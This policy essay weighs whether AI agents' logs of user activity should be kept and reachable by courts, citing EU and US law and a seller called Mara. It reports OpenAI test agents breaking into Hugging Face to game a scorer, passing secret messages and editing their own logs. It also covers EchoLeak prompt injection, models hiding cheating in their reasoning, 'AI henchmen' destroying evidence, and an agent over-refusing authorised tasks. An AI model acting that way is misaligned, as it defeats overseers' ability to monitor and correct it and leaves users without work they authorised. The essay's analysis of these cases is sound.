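In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) say that people should be able to trace any consequential action by an agent to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few documented systems reliably allow all three. For a single tool call, Surapani and colleagues would want a record of who passed authority to whom, what operation the agent requested and on what target, the parameters, the limits of the task, and where the content that prompted the call came from. Such a record can also protect the user, as Mara's instruction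 to describe the wear honestly would protect her.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal about what to keep and for how long, with the aim of helping people investigate accidents. It recommends that companies store complete inputs and outputs by default, both for the model and for the software around it, along with timestamps, location data and anonymised identifiers for the user and session. It also recommends recording the state of a tool before and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The default period could be short, and the paper considers Anthropic's 30 days a reasonable model, with extensions if an investigation needs them. It suggests keeping logs longer when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's accounts, which are also the uses people are most likely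 to sue over.

### What EU law will require

The main binding duties to keep logs are in the EU's AI Act and apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act defines a provider as the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer as an organisation or professional that uses it, so a person who uses an agent for private purposes is neither.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
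| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* gives most companies purposes their logs must serve, not a list of events to record. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists three purposes. The log must help people identify when the system becomes risky or changes substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For these, the log must include the period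 of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An employer's recruitment agent might therefore comply without storing every prompt or any written reasoning. A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may settle more of the detail. According to ComplexDiscovery, it went to its final ballot on 28 August 2026.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that came into force six days earlier, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.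 The 2027 date would probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but the Act's logging rules would probably never cover one that sells a private person's bicycle.

Supporters of complete logs can cite the Act as proof that legislators consider automatic records necessary for risky systems. It gives less support to the idea that the records exist for courts. None of the three purposes is to compensate a victim, and six months is short for a lawsuit, since an injured person often has years to sue. ComplexDiscovery is right that the postponement won't delay the disputes, and until the new dates, companies will answer them with whatever records they chose to keep. In the United States, a Senate bill on consumer agents, the AI AGENT Act, would require auditable records in real time, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

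### The argument and its weak points

Put together, the case for letting courts reach complete logs makes four claims:

1. Agents sometimes harm people other than their users.
2. Without a record, nobody can tell whether the user, the agent or the provider was at fault.
3. A court that has to decide who was at fault is entitled to the relevant evidence.
4. An agent that erased its record on request would make wrongdoing safer.

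AI agents can harm people other than their users. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but anyone could have sent such an email, and the data could have been about people who never used Copilot.

Working out who was at fault is harder with an agent than with a human assistant, because more people influence what the agent does. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, lists four such parties: the company that trains the model, the host that sets its standing instructions, the developer that adds prompts and tools, and the user. Any of them could have caused the words "no damage" to appear in Mara's listing. Mara might have asked for the lie,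 the model might have misread her request, the developer might have told the agent to write cheerful sales copy, or a stranger's email might have contained a hidden instruction. The buyer would see the same listing in every case, and only a record of what went into the model could show which had happened.

But a court doesn't always need to distinguish them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which ComplexDiscovery cites, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat an airline's chatbot as a separate legal entity and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a passenger. The passenger did not need the chatbot's log to win. If the law made users or providers pay for any harm their agents caused, an injured buyer could often recover without reading anyone's private conversations. The log matters more when guilt depends on what someone knew, as in fraud, or when the user and the provider each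 say the other should pay. Nobody yet knows how courts will divide the losses. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) suggests that companies could be liable when agents they made go wrong on their own, while Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act does not address the question for consumer agents.

The law on human agents gives the claim about courts good support. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, one major and often overlooked purpose of that law is to protect the third parties an agent deals with. The law also requires loyalty only within legal limits. A human assistant who answers truthfully under oath about a crack in a frame has not betrayed their employer, and it's hard to see why producing an AI agent's log under a court order would be worse.

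Court access also lets users obtain evidence against providers. Ezell and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news stories and voluntary reports, and that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. A provider whose agent told Mara that the crack was probably just in the paint has little reason to volunteer that log entry. If she couldn't compel the provider to produce it, her defence would depend on her own copy or on the provider's goodwill.

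But the right to relevant evidence is narrower than a right to the whole log, because relevance, proportionality and privilege limit what an opponent can get. It also applies mostly to records that already exist. Courts don't normally expect private people to document their lives in case somebody sues them, and Mara could have sold the bicycle in person without writing anything down. Supporters therefore need another reason to require agents to create the record.

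Logs may also be unreliable. US evidence rules generally admit records that an organisation makes in the course of its regular activity, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. ComplexDiscovery notes that the log that would clear a company may have been written by the system the company is defending. Mara would likewise be relying on an agent's account of its own mistake.

### Agents as henchmen

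The case for requiring logs rests mainly on a worry about crime. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines a loyal agent as one that consistently acts for the benefit of its principal, the person it works for, and follows that person's instructions. The paper distinguishes loyal agents that refuse to break the law for their principals, which it calls law-following AIs, from "AI henchmen", which break the law when doing so is to their principals' advantage and obey it when the consequences of getting caught would be too severe. It compares a henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

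O'Keefe and colleagues think that an AI henchman would be better at crime than a human accomplice. Human accomplices sometimes testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, but an agent has no selfish reason to do so. It might be willing to fabricate or destroy evidence. It could hide its crimes even from the person it served, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. It could also have an erasable memory, which would leave less evidence for the police. O'Keefe and colleagues cite ChatGPT's temporary chats, which OpenAI deletes after 30 days, as an existing example. They expect healthy demand for henchmen if the law allows them, since many ordinary people might not mind an agent that cut a few legal corners for them.

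A strong argument for complete logs is that agents can replace people who might have become witnesses. Serious wrongdoing usually requires help, and people are deterred partly because anyone who helps them could testify. If one agent can do the work of several helpers and erases its records on request, a company officer could organise a fraud that previously needed an accountant, an assistant and a lawyer, and nobody else would know.

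A duty to keep complete logs may not catch the people O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind. A careful criminal can run a freely downloadable model on a private computer and turn off logging. A duty on commercial providers would mostly produce evidence against people who, like Mara, weren't planning anything and didn't think about records. That evidence may still be worth having, since careless people also hurt others, but this justification is different from the one about henchmen.

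O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should require agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse illegal actions, including violations of core constitutional and criminal law. They are most concerned about government because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being held to account afterwards. They do not propose complete logs as the remedy. An agent that met their requirement would refuse to delete relevant evidence once its user expected a lawsuit, because the deletion would be unlawful, but it would have no general reason to keep everything before then. Taken alone, the proposal supports a ban on destroying evidence, which is much narrower than a duty to create it.

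Supporters of complete logs can answer that somebody has to check whether an agent follows the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical constraints on building legal compliance into AI systems. If developers can't guarantee compliance, a record of what the agent did becomes more important. This answer is most convincing for AI agents used by governments. The public has a strong claim to know how officials use them, and an official acting in that role has a weaker claim to privacy than someone selling a bicycle.

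### What the records showed after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them and did not intend the attack. Investigators relied on detailed logs at nearly every stage, which makes the case one of the clearest examples of how such logs can help an agent's victim.

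Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and, in hours instead of days, rebuilt the timeline, identified which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran an openly available model on its own computers, so the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials outside the company.

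Hugging Face couldn't tell from the log who was responsible, and when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

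This is good evidence that a victim's records may not be enough. Hugging Face could show in detail what had happened, but identifying who was behind the attack depended on information from the company that ran the agents. The case also shows a limit on what courts can do, because a victim has to know where to send a subpoena. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, but OpenAI discovered that its own agents were involved and announced it on 21 July, before anyone compelled it to.

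Investigators needed a fuller record to establish the agents' motive. OpenAI gave about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. Forlini reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers without solving the problems properly, and they wanted to make the scorer accept those answers. News reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test. A log of actions alone might have fitted either explanation, and a company trying to prevent a repeat would want to know which was right.

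Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence. Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match the process that produced a model's behaviour. They also cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating and the models learned to hide it. If reasoning traces regularly appeared in lawsuits, providers would have a commercial motive to train their agents to write harmless-looking ones, which would make the traces less useful to safety researchers too.

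The agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions. METR and Redwood describe this as a large project, often with one lead agent assigning the work. If an agent can edit its own log, the log can't be used to hold the agent accountable, so supporters insist on tamper-evident logs, which let readers detect later changes.

Detailed logs existed, but nobody read them in time. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened, and later admitted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also decided how much outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood covered only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack began in May. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants investigators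 of such incidents to have complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models themselves.

The case therefore supports keeping detailed records and having independent people read them. It is much weaker evidence for opening ordinary users' records to their opponents. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, so the transcripts contained no customer's medical emails or late-night questions. The people who read them were trying to understand the agents, not win a lawsuit. In a dispute like Mara's, the log would contain details of her private life, and the first outsider to read it would be the buyer's lawyer.

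### Is the log really about the agent?

Critics of complete logging say that most of a log is about the user and has little to do with whether the agent is safe. Mara's log seems to support this, since only two of its eight entries are solely about the agent's conduct. OpenTelemetry's default settings also suggest that engineers can often manage without logs of what users write.

Ezell and colleagues provide the best reply, because they match each kind of record with the causes of failure it can reveal. They put the causes in three groups:

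- **System factors**, which come from how the developer trained and built the agent.
- **Contextual factors**, such as a vague request or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors**, in which the agent misreads something, chooses badly or carries out a step wrongly.

In their scheme, the model's reasoning, its actions and the timestamps help with all three groups. The user's prompts and the outside content the agent reads help only with contextual factors.

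This partly supports the critics, since it suggests that an investigator learns most from what the agent produced. But an agent's mistakes often make sense only next to the request. An engineer who saw only the words "no damage" could not tell that the agent had ignored an instruction to be honest. Ezell and colleagues add that investigators need the model's complete inputs to rerun an incident. Public notices about EchoLeak explain what happened but not why the assistant complied. To find out, investigators would need the malicious email, the prompts and the model's reasoning.

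Splitting the log into parts about the user and parts about the agent would not work well either. An agent's reasoning may be the most revealing thing it produces, and some of that reasoning is about the user, such as the agent's guess about Mara's motives. Any rule that keeps the reasoning for safety purposes will also keep a good deal of private material.

So the critics are probably wrong that investigators could do without the private parts. Their objection to who else could read those parts is stronger, and it matters more if the private material has to exist, as supporters argue. Ezell and colleagues would put a redacted log in the incident report and keep the fuller version for investigators who ask for it. That is a reasonable way to protect users from curious readers of the report, but a judge could still order the fuller version to be produced in a lawsuit.

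### The comparison with a human assistant

Critics also point out that no human assistant writes everything down. People have always been able to act through assistants who forgot most of what they heard, so it seems odd that using software instead should create a transcript.

Supporters can reply that courts had evidence even without a transcript, because a human assistant is a witness. A lawyer can call the assistant to testify, ask follow-up questions and watch the assistant hesitate. An assistant who lies under oath risks prison, and one who helped with a fraud can be sued or offered a deal to talk. None of this works on an AI agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that an agent has no assets or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot discipline it directly. Asking the model later what it did isn't a good substitute for testimony, because the provider may have replaced the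 model by then, and even the same model may produce a plausible story instead of a memory. If the agent also keeps no log, a person who acts through it leaves less evidence than a person who acts through an employee, and the buyer of a cracked bicycle is worse off because the seller used an AI agent.

This is probably the supporters' best reply, and it is a good argument for keeping some record, but it doesn't justify a complete one. People tend to remember what seemed important. If Mara had employed a person to sell the bicycle, that person would probably remember that she asked about a crack, what answer she got and whether she saw the advertisement before it went up. They would probably not remember the fourteen emails they opened while looking for a receipt, or that one of them came from a clinic.

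A lawyer also has to know roughly what to ask a witness. With a log, the lawyer can search for words, sort by date and find things nobody suspected, as the Michigan salesman's former employer did when it found his question about a deleted email. A record that only replaced a witness would contain the user's instructions, the agent's significant actions, its warnings and the approvals it received. In Mara's case, it would leave out the mailbox search, the duplicate listing and the agent's speculation about her motives. It would still include her question about the crack, because a human assistant would also have had to answer questions about that.

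## The case that an agent should not keep evidence against its user

Even a record limited to what a human assistant would remember contains Mara's question about the crack. The opposing view is that her agent should never have kept that question, because the agent works for her and could have sold the bicycle without storing a transcript.

Writers on loyal AI agents rarely argue that an agent should not keep evidence against its user. Most worry about companies that bias agents towards the companies' own profits, and they mention courts mainly as places where users can sue. An argument that loyalty limits what an agent may log has to start from the law on human agents.

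### Loyalty and confidentiality in the law of agency

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else (the principal) and under that person's control. Employees, brokers and lawyers are all agents. They are also fiduciaries, meaning they owe the principal a duty of loyalty. The usual formula is that the agent must act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the relationship (legal scholar Noam Kolt, quoted in Goodman (2026), *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). A broker who takes a secret commission on a deal they recommend breaks this duty.

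An agent also has a duty of confidentiality to its principal. It may not use or share the principal's private information for its own purposes or a third party's. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades stocks using information from a client. The lawyer breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing.

A duty of confidentiality restricts what an agent may volunteer, while privilege is a rule of evidence that restricts what a court can compel the agent to disclose. A lawyer's client has both protections. A secretary's employer normally has only confidentiality, so the secretary must not volunteer the employer's secrets but must answer questions about them in court.

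### Why scholars doubt that software can owe these duties

The law treats software as its user's instrument. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that a duty on the software itself would be unenforceable because an AI agent isn't a legal person. The common law probably wouldn't place the duty on the company behind the agent either, since a principal has to control the agent's actions directly. They therefore use agency law as a template for a new duty that legislators or regulators would have to create.

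*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no express duty of loyalty or confidentiality in any of them. The terms mostly warned users against relying on the output and capped the company's liability, and paying for a premium plan generally didn't change this. OpenAI's agreement for business customers expressly states that neither side is the other's agent.

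It is also hard to say what loyalty would require of an AI agent. Goodman points out that shoppers weigh price and quality against status and ethics, often without saying so. An agent that misjudges these priorities may look just like one that favours its provider. Kolt found that applying a duty of loyalty to AI agents is difficult and would need new mechanisms in both their design and regulation.

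The argument over software matters less for logs than it first seems, because the company, not the model, decides whether to store a conversation for 30 days or 400. A duty about records therefore makes most sense if the company bears it.

Greenwood proposes that companies accept such duties by contract, and notes that some already do. Vendors of software for lawyers routinely agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, because the firm's clients might otherwise lose their privilege. They promise to use the data only to deliver the service, and they give the firm rights to delete and to audit. Greenwood thinks agent companies could offer consumers the same terms at a higher price. Those terms would stop Mara's provider from volunteering her log, but they wouldn't protect it from a valid court order, because the law firm's extra protection comes from the lawyer's privilege, not the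 contract.

### Stanford's proposal for a duty on companies

In August 2026 Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, called on Congress to make developers and deployers fiduciaries. Developers train the underlying model, and deployers run the agent for users. The duty would apply only while an agent acts with a user's authority, and only within the task. Congress would start with fields such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. It would involve at least four obligations:

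1. **Disclosure.** Companies would reveal referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
2. **No harmful steering.** They could not push users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. **Limited use of data.** They would use what the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
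4. **Consent to serious actions.** The agent would need the user's express approval before certain high-stakes steps.

The proposal does not address compelled disclosure. Its obligation on data comes closest, since a buyer's lawyer who reads Mara's log is not carrying out Mara's instructions. But the other uses Genasci Smith and colleagues list are advertising, model training, sales to third parties and the company's own commercial benefit, and nothing in the proposal suggests they meant to override a court.

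In places they want more evidence. They complain that regulators and courts have no record tying a harmful action to the responsible party, because agents log in as their users. They also want companies to tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, when an agent acts without authority or causes financial damage, which a company can do only if it has recorded what the agent did. Their proposed privacy law would still have helped Mara. It would limit agents to the data a task requires, and an agent looking for one receipt had no need to open an email from a clinic.

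### The deletion exception in the AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, deals with records. It would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or manage accounts for them on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) lists "a duty of loyalty to their user" among the bill's features.

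The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released in June, imposes the duties on the agent itself, an approach that Genasci Smith and colleagues consider unenforceable. It also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and holds the provider responsible for a pattern of violations, so a single violation against one user might not be enough.

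Under the June draft, the agent must "maintain real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and give them to the user on request. The draft exempts records that the user has "previously directed a custodial user agent to delete".

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. Little seems to have changed from the June draft, since the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the introduced version has the same 25 pages and cites the same sections of federal law. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill describes duties that nobody can waive, including "real-time auditable records", but doesn't mention the exception. The June draft uses "auditable" only in directing NIST to develop technical standards, and Genasci Smith and colleagues note that nothing would require providers to adopt these. The exception is short enough to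 have changed without affecting the page count, so what it would mean for Mara depends on whether the June wording survived.

The June wording is also ambiguous. If the exception applies to the whole duty, an agent need not keep a record once the user has told it to delete that record. If it applies only to the duty to hand records over, the provider could keep a copy that Mara couldn't see but a court could order it to produce, which would be the worst outcome for her. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the draft, fits the second reading better because it attaches the exception to providing the records, but that may just be loose drafting. Warner seems more likely to have intended the first reading, because an instruction to delete is pointless if the record survives.

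Neither reading clearly requires the provider to delete anything. The draft bars it from keeping user data for advertising, profiling, sale or any other "secondary commercial purpose", but a provider could say it was keeping the log for safety research or its own legal defence. Congress could fix this with one sentence requiring providers to delete logs on request.

It is also unclear whether Mara could tell the agent on the first day to delete everything after each task. The exception covers "any records", which seems to allow it. But another clause prevents users from waiving the agent's duties by any form of consent, and a standing order to delete all records looks a lot like a waiver. The FTC, which would write the detailed rules, might have to decide.

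### What the exception would mean for Mara

The Act might not apply to Mara's sale. Her marketplace would have to be large enough, and the bill expects agents to use a special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not deal with agents that control a user's browser and act as the user.

If it did apply, the provider would have to record less than one might expect. The June draft covers the agent's actions, which clearly include the mailbox search, the draft listing and the two posts, but probably not Mara's instruction, her question, the agent's reasoning or her click on "Approve". A provider could comply without storing either the question that hurts her most or her request for an honest description.

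Suppose the full log exists and Mara tells her agent to delete it on the afternoon of the sale. Nobody has complained, and people are generally free to discard their own papers when they have no reason to expect a dispute. The agent may comply, on the more natural reading of the exception. But if Mara deleted the log because she thought the frame might fail, a court might find that she already expected a dispute. Deleting the log would also destroy entries that help her, including the agent's baseless reassurance about the crack.

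Once the buyer's letter arrives, Mara has a duty to preserve the record. The June draft excuses the agent from keeping a record, but it does not mention lawsuits, subpoenas or preservation, and it does not excuse Mara for destroying evidence. A court could penalise her for ordering the deletion even if the agent broke no rule by obeying. The agent probably should not obey, because the draft requires the care of an "ordinarily prudent person", and a prudent assistant would not destroy the record the day after such a letter arrived.

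If Mara deletes nothing, the Act could make it easier for the buyer to get her agent's records. In discovery, a party who has a legal right to obtain a document usually counts as controlling it. The Act would give Mara that right over the records, so her lawyer could no longer argue that only the provider could get them.

The bill is still before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, and Warner would then have to introduce it again.

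### Delegating without creating a witness

The best argument against keeping the evidence is that when people hand ordinary tasks to software, it records doubts that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. If Mara had sold the bicycle herself, she might have noticed the crack and wondered whether it mattered without leaving any document. Because she asked her agent, there is a timestamped record of her doubt that could be used as evidence against her.

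An agent also works best when its user tells it everything relevant. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue more generally that an agent can act better the more data it can see. But if opponents can read the agent's log, users are penalised for being open with the agent. Mara asked about the crack, as a careful seller would, and the log makes her look worse than a seller who saw the same crack and said nothing. A loyal human assistant would not create that risk for an employer unless the job called for it. If an AI agent does so by default, people must either withhold information it needs or do the task themselves.

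This argument requires only that an agent record no more than the task needs. The agent would not have to lie, defy a court order or destroy a record once a dispute is foreseeable. That makes the argument easier to defend than the conduct of the AI henchmen O'Keefe and colleagues describe, although a dishonest user would also benefit from a sparse record.

Supporters can add that users have few other protections. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff said that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, and US law has no special privilege for AI conversations. Encryption can keep the provider from reading a log, but a court can still order Mara to produce her own copy, so the surest protection is not to keep a log at all.

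That protection may harm someone else, in this case the injured buyer, though less than it first appears. In most of the United States, a seller's factual description of goods counts as a promise that they match it, whether or not the seller knew better. The listing said "no damage" and the frame was cracked, so the buyer could probably bring a claim without seeing Mara's question. But the buyer would lose the best proof of fraud, and with it the chance of punitive damages. The argument is therefore weakest in criminal cases, which usually depend on what the user knew.

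### The loyal secretary in the witness box

Supporters of complete logs are right that a human assistant who testifies truthfully isn't disloyal. A judge can order a secretary to answer questions despite a duty of confidentiality, and a secretary who still refuses can go to jail for contempt. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's loyalty to its user doesn't make the user immune from evidence.

The usual reply is that a secretary keeps no verbatim record. Watergate shows how much such a record can matter. In November 1973 Rose Mary Woods, Richard Nixon's secretary for more than twenty years, testified under oath that she might have accidentally caused part of the 18½-minute gap in one of his White House tapes. Her testimony was embarrassing, but the tapes did Nixon far more harm. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered him to surrender them, and he resigned in August, days after releasing one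 in which he approved a plan to obstruct the FBI's investigation.

Some secretaries keep shorthand notes, minutes and appointment diaries, and courts can demand those too. So the law doesn't distinguish between an assistant's memory and an assistant's notes in the way suggested in the reply. But with human assistants, somebody decides what to write down. An employer can say "don't minute that", which is lawful in most private settings if no dispute is expected and no special rule requires a record, as rules do for stockbrokers and many public officials. Unless someone changes the settings, an AI agent's log often records everything, including remarks that neither an employer nor a secretary would have thought worth noting.

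A human assistant might have forgotten Mara's question by the trial, and no law required the assistant to write it down. The court would have had to rely on whatever the assistant remembered. This weakens the argument that a log should preserve everything a human witness could have told the court. The comparison supports letting Mara choose what goes in the notes, as employers always have, until she can expect a lawsuit, but it doesn't support letting her hide notes that already exist.

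### Checking loyalty without reading users' logs

One objection is that nobody can tell whether an agent is loyal unless it keeps a record. Mara can't see which marketplaces her agent rejected or why. Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce a duty of loyalty, partly because users usually can't see the steering that breaches it.

Greenwood shows that one can test an agent's loyalty without reading any real user's log. The evaluation gives an agent a contract that lists the provider's duties and a file of the user's authorisations, such as spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. The agent then faces 47 invented scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. Simple programs check for specific behaviour, such as whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm a transaction. Another AI model then judges whether the whole response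 was what a loyal agent would have given. The reported run tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Check in Greenwood's evaluation | Consumer scenarios passed | Business scenarios passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the user a chance to confirm | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Was not swayed by payments from sellers | 2 of 2 to which it applied | 1 of 1 to which it applied |
| Overall response judged loyal | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |

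Greenwood highlights a failure of excessive caution. The model sometimes refused tasks that the user had authorised, citing doubts about its authority that the scenario didn't justify. An agent that won't act also serves its user poorly, and the simple checks would have missed this failure.

The results are encouraging but limited. Only three scenarios tested whether a seller's money influenced the agent, which is the central worry about loyalty. The model was old and had explicit instructions to be loyal, which a company that profits from steering its users is unlikely to write. Greenwood presents the scores as properties of this set of scenarios, not as broad proof. Even a much better test could show only that an agent tends to be loyal, not whether it was loyal to Mara on the morning she sold the bicycle.

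That requires a record of the sale. Goodman suggests that a trail of an agent's goals and steps might expose a "double-agent" that secretly works for a platform, but adds that reliable records of why an agent acted do not yet exist. A record of the choices the agent faced would be easier to produce. Suppose Mara's agent picked its marketplace because the marketplace pays the provider a commission. To discover this, she would need to know which marketplaces the agent compared, what each charged and who paid whom, but the record would not need to include her question about the crack.

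A loyalty check does need some information about what the user wanted, or nobody could tell whether the agent delivered it. Greenwood's authorisation file is a sensible way to limit how much. An auditor could compare the agent's choices with a page of settings that Mara wrote deliberately, without reading everything she typed. The method would miss preferences she never put in the file, and Goodman's point about honest wrong guesses also applies.

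So the objection is partly right. Loyalty does require a record, but mostly of the agent's choices and the company's interests, and much less of what the user confided. Even that record could still harm Mara, because any honest account of the agent's own actions would include the false words "no damage."

### When an employer supplies the agent

Much of this argument depends on the user also being the principal, which is often not the case at work. The employer chooses the agent, pays for it, sets its standing instructions and can read the record, while the employee types the requests. Under ordinary agency law the employee is also the employer's agent, so an AI system that helps with the job is part of the employer's equipment. By default, any loyalty it owes is to the company.

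The proposals for loyal agents barely deal with this. Genasci Smith and colleagues limit the duty they propose to consumer settings. In Warner's framework, customers may be "individuals or businesses", so a company that appoints an agent would probably be the user the bill protects. Greenwood's evaluation has a "dual fiduciary" check, but it applied to only one scenario, which the model passed.

Suppose Mara works in a bicycle shop and uses the shop's agent to write the listing for a cracked bicycle. If the buyer sues, the law will generally treat the shop as knowing what Mara knew about the crack, so the shop has a reason to want no record of her asking the agent about it. But the same log might show that Mara raised the crack with her manager, who told her to leave it out. If a rule let principals keep evidence out of the log, the shop could remove Mara's best proof that she tried to be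 honest.

The same rule would be dangerous if company officers could use it against their own company. An officer can't reasonably ask the company's agent to hide information from the company. If Krafton's chief executive had used a company agent instead of ChatGPT to plan how to avoid paying the studio, the agent's loyalty would have been to Krafton, and the board might have had good reason to want to read the plan before he carried it out.

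Employees do have a strong claim to know whose agent they are talking to. Company lawyers face the same problem when they interview staff, so they give an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. The warning tells the employee that the lawyer represents the company, not the employee, and that the company may later disclose what the employee says. A workplace agent could display a similar notice at the start of each session. Mara would then know to take a question about her clinic elsewhere, and to put her question about the crack in writing if she wanted proof that she had asked.

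## The case for keeping logs but restricting their use

The third view is that an agent should keep a full record and safety investigators should be able to read it, but the law should limit how anyone can use it against the user. Unlike a notice at the start of a session about who can read the log, these limits would restrict what readers do with it. Mara's provider could find out why its agent wrote "no damage", but the buyer's lawyer would have to meet some legal condition before reading Mara's question about the crack.

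Lawmakers have at least four tools for this, which protect different things:

| Tool | How it works | What it would do for Mara |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | Keeps certain communications out of evidence, however relevant they are | The buyer couldn't get her question, but could still ask her under oath whether she had seen the crack |
| Use restriction | Lets people keep and read a record for one purpose and bars it for others | Engineers could study the log, but the buyer couldn't use it to prove fraud |
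| Immunity for self-reporting | Reduces or removes the penalty for someone who promptly reports their own mistake | She might escape a fine by reporting the false listing, but would still owe the buyer compensation |
| Protective order | Lets an opponent see material but limits who else sees it and why | The buyer's lawyer would read her question but couldn't publish it |

A use restriction protects users much less if people can act on what they learned from the log. An investigator who read Mara's log might tell the police, who could then look for a friend she had shown the crack to. When US prosecutors force a witness to testify despite the right against self-incrimination, they generally can't use the testimony, or any evidence it led them to, against that witness. A restriction on agent logs would need a similar rule to protect the user.

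### Proposals for an AI privilege

Most of the public debate has been about privilege. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, argued that conversations with AI need the same protection society gives to what people tell doctors and lawyers. He made exceptions for threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and large-scale dangers such as a massive cyberattack, which OpenAI might still refer to its human reviewers. These exceptions concern what OpenAI's staff may read and leave open what a court could order in an ordinary fraud case.

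A broad privilege would also benefit Altman's company, OpenAI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* notes that courts can order a provider that is being sued to disclose chats, as in The New York Times's case against OpenAI. The privilege might keep those records from people with a claim against the company.

The Arizona House of Representatives' one-sentence *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a communication with an AI privileged if the person would have had a privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional. *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace* (Sievers, 2026) reports that its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican and a lawyer, said people need to speak frankly, including about things they may have done wrong, to get good medical or legal advice. He wanted the courts to work out the details.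 A House committee approved the bill 6–0 in February and the full House passed it, but according to BillTrack50 (2026), a Senate committee held it in March and it died in June.

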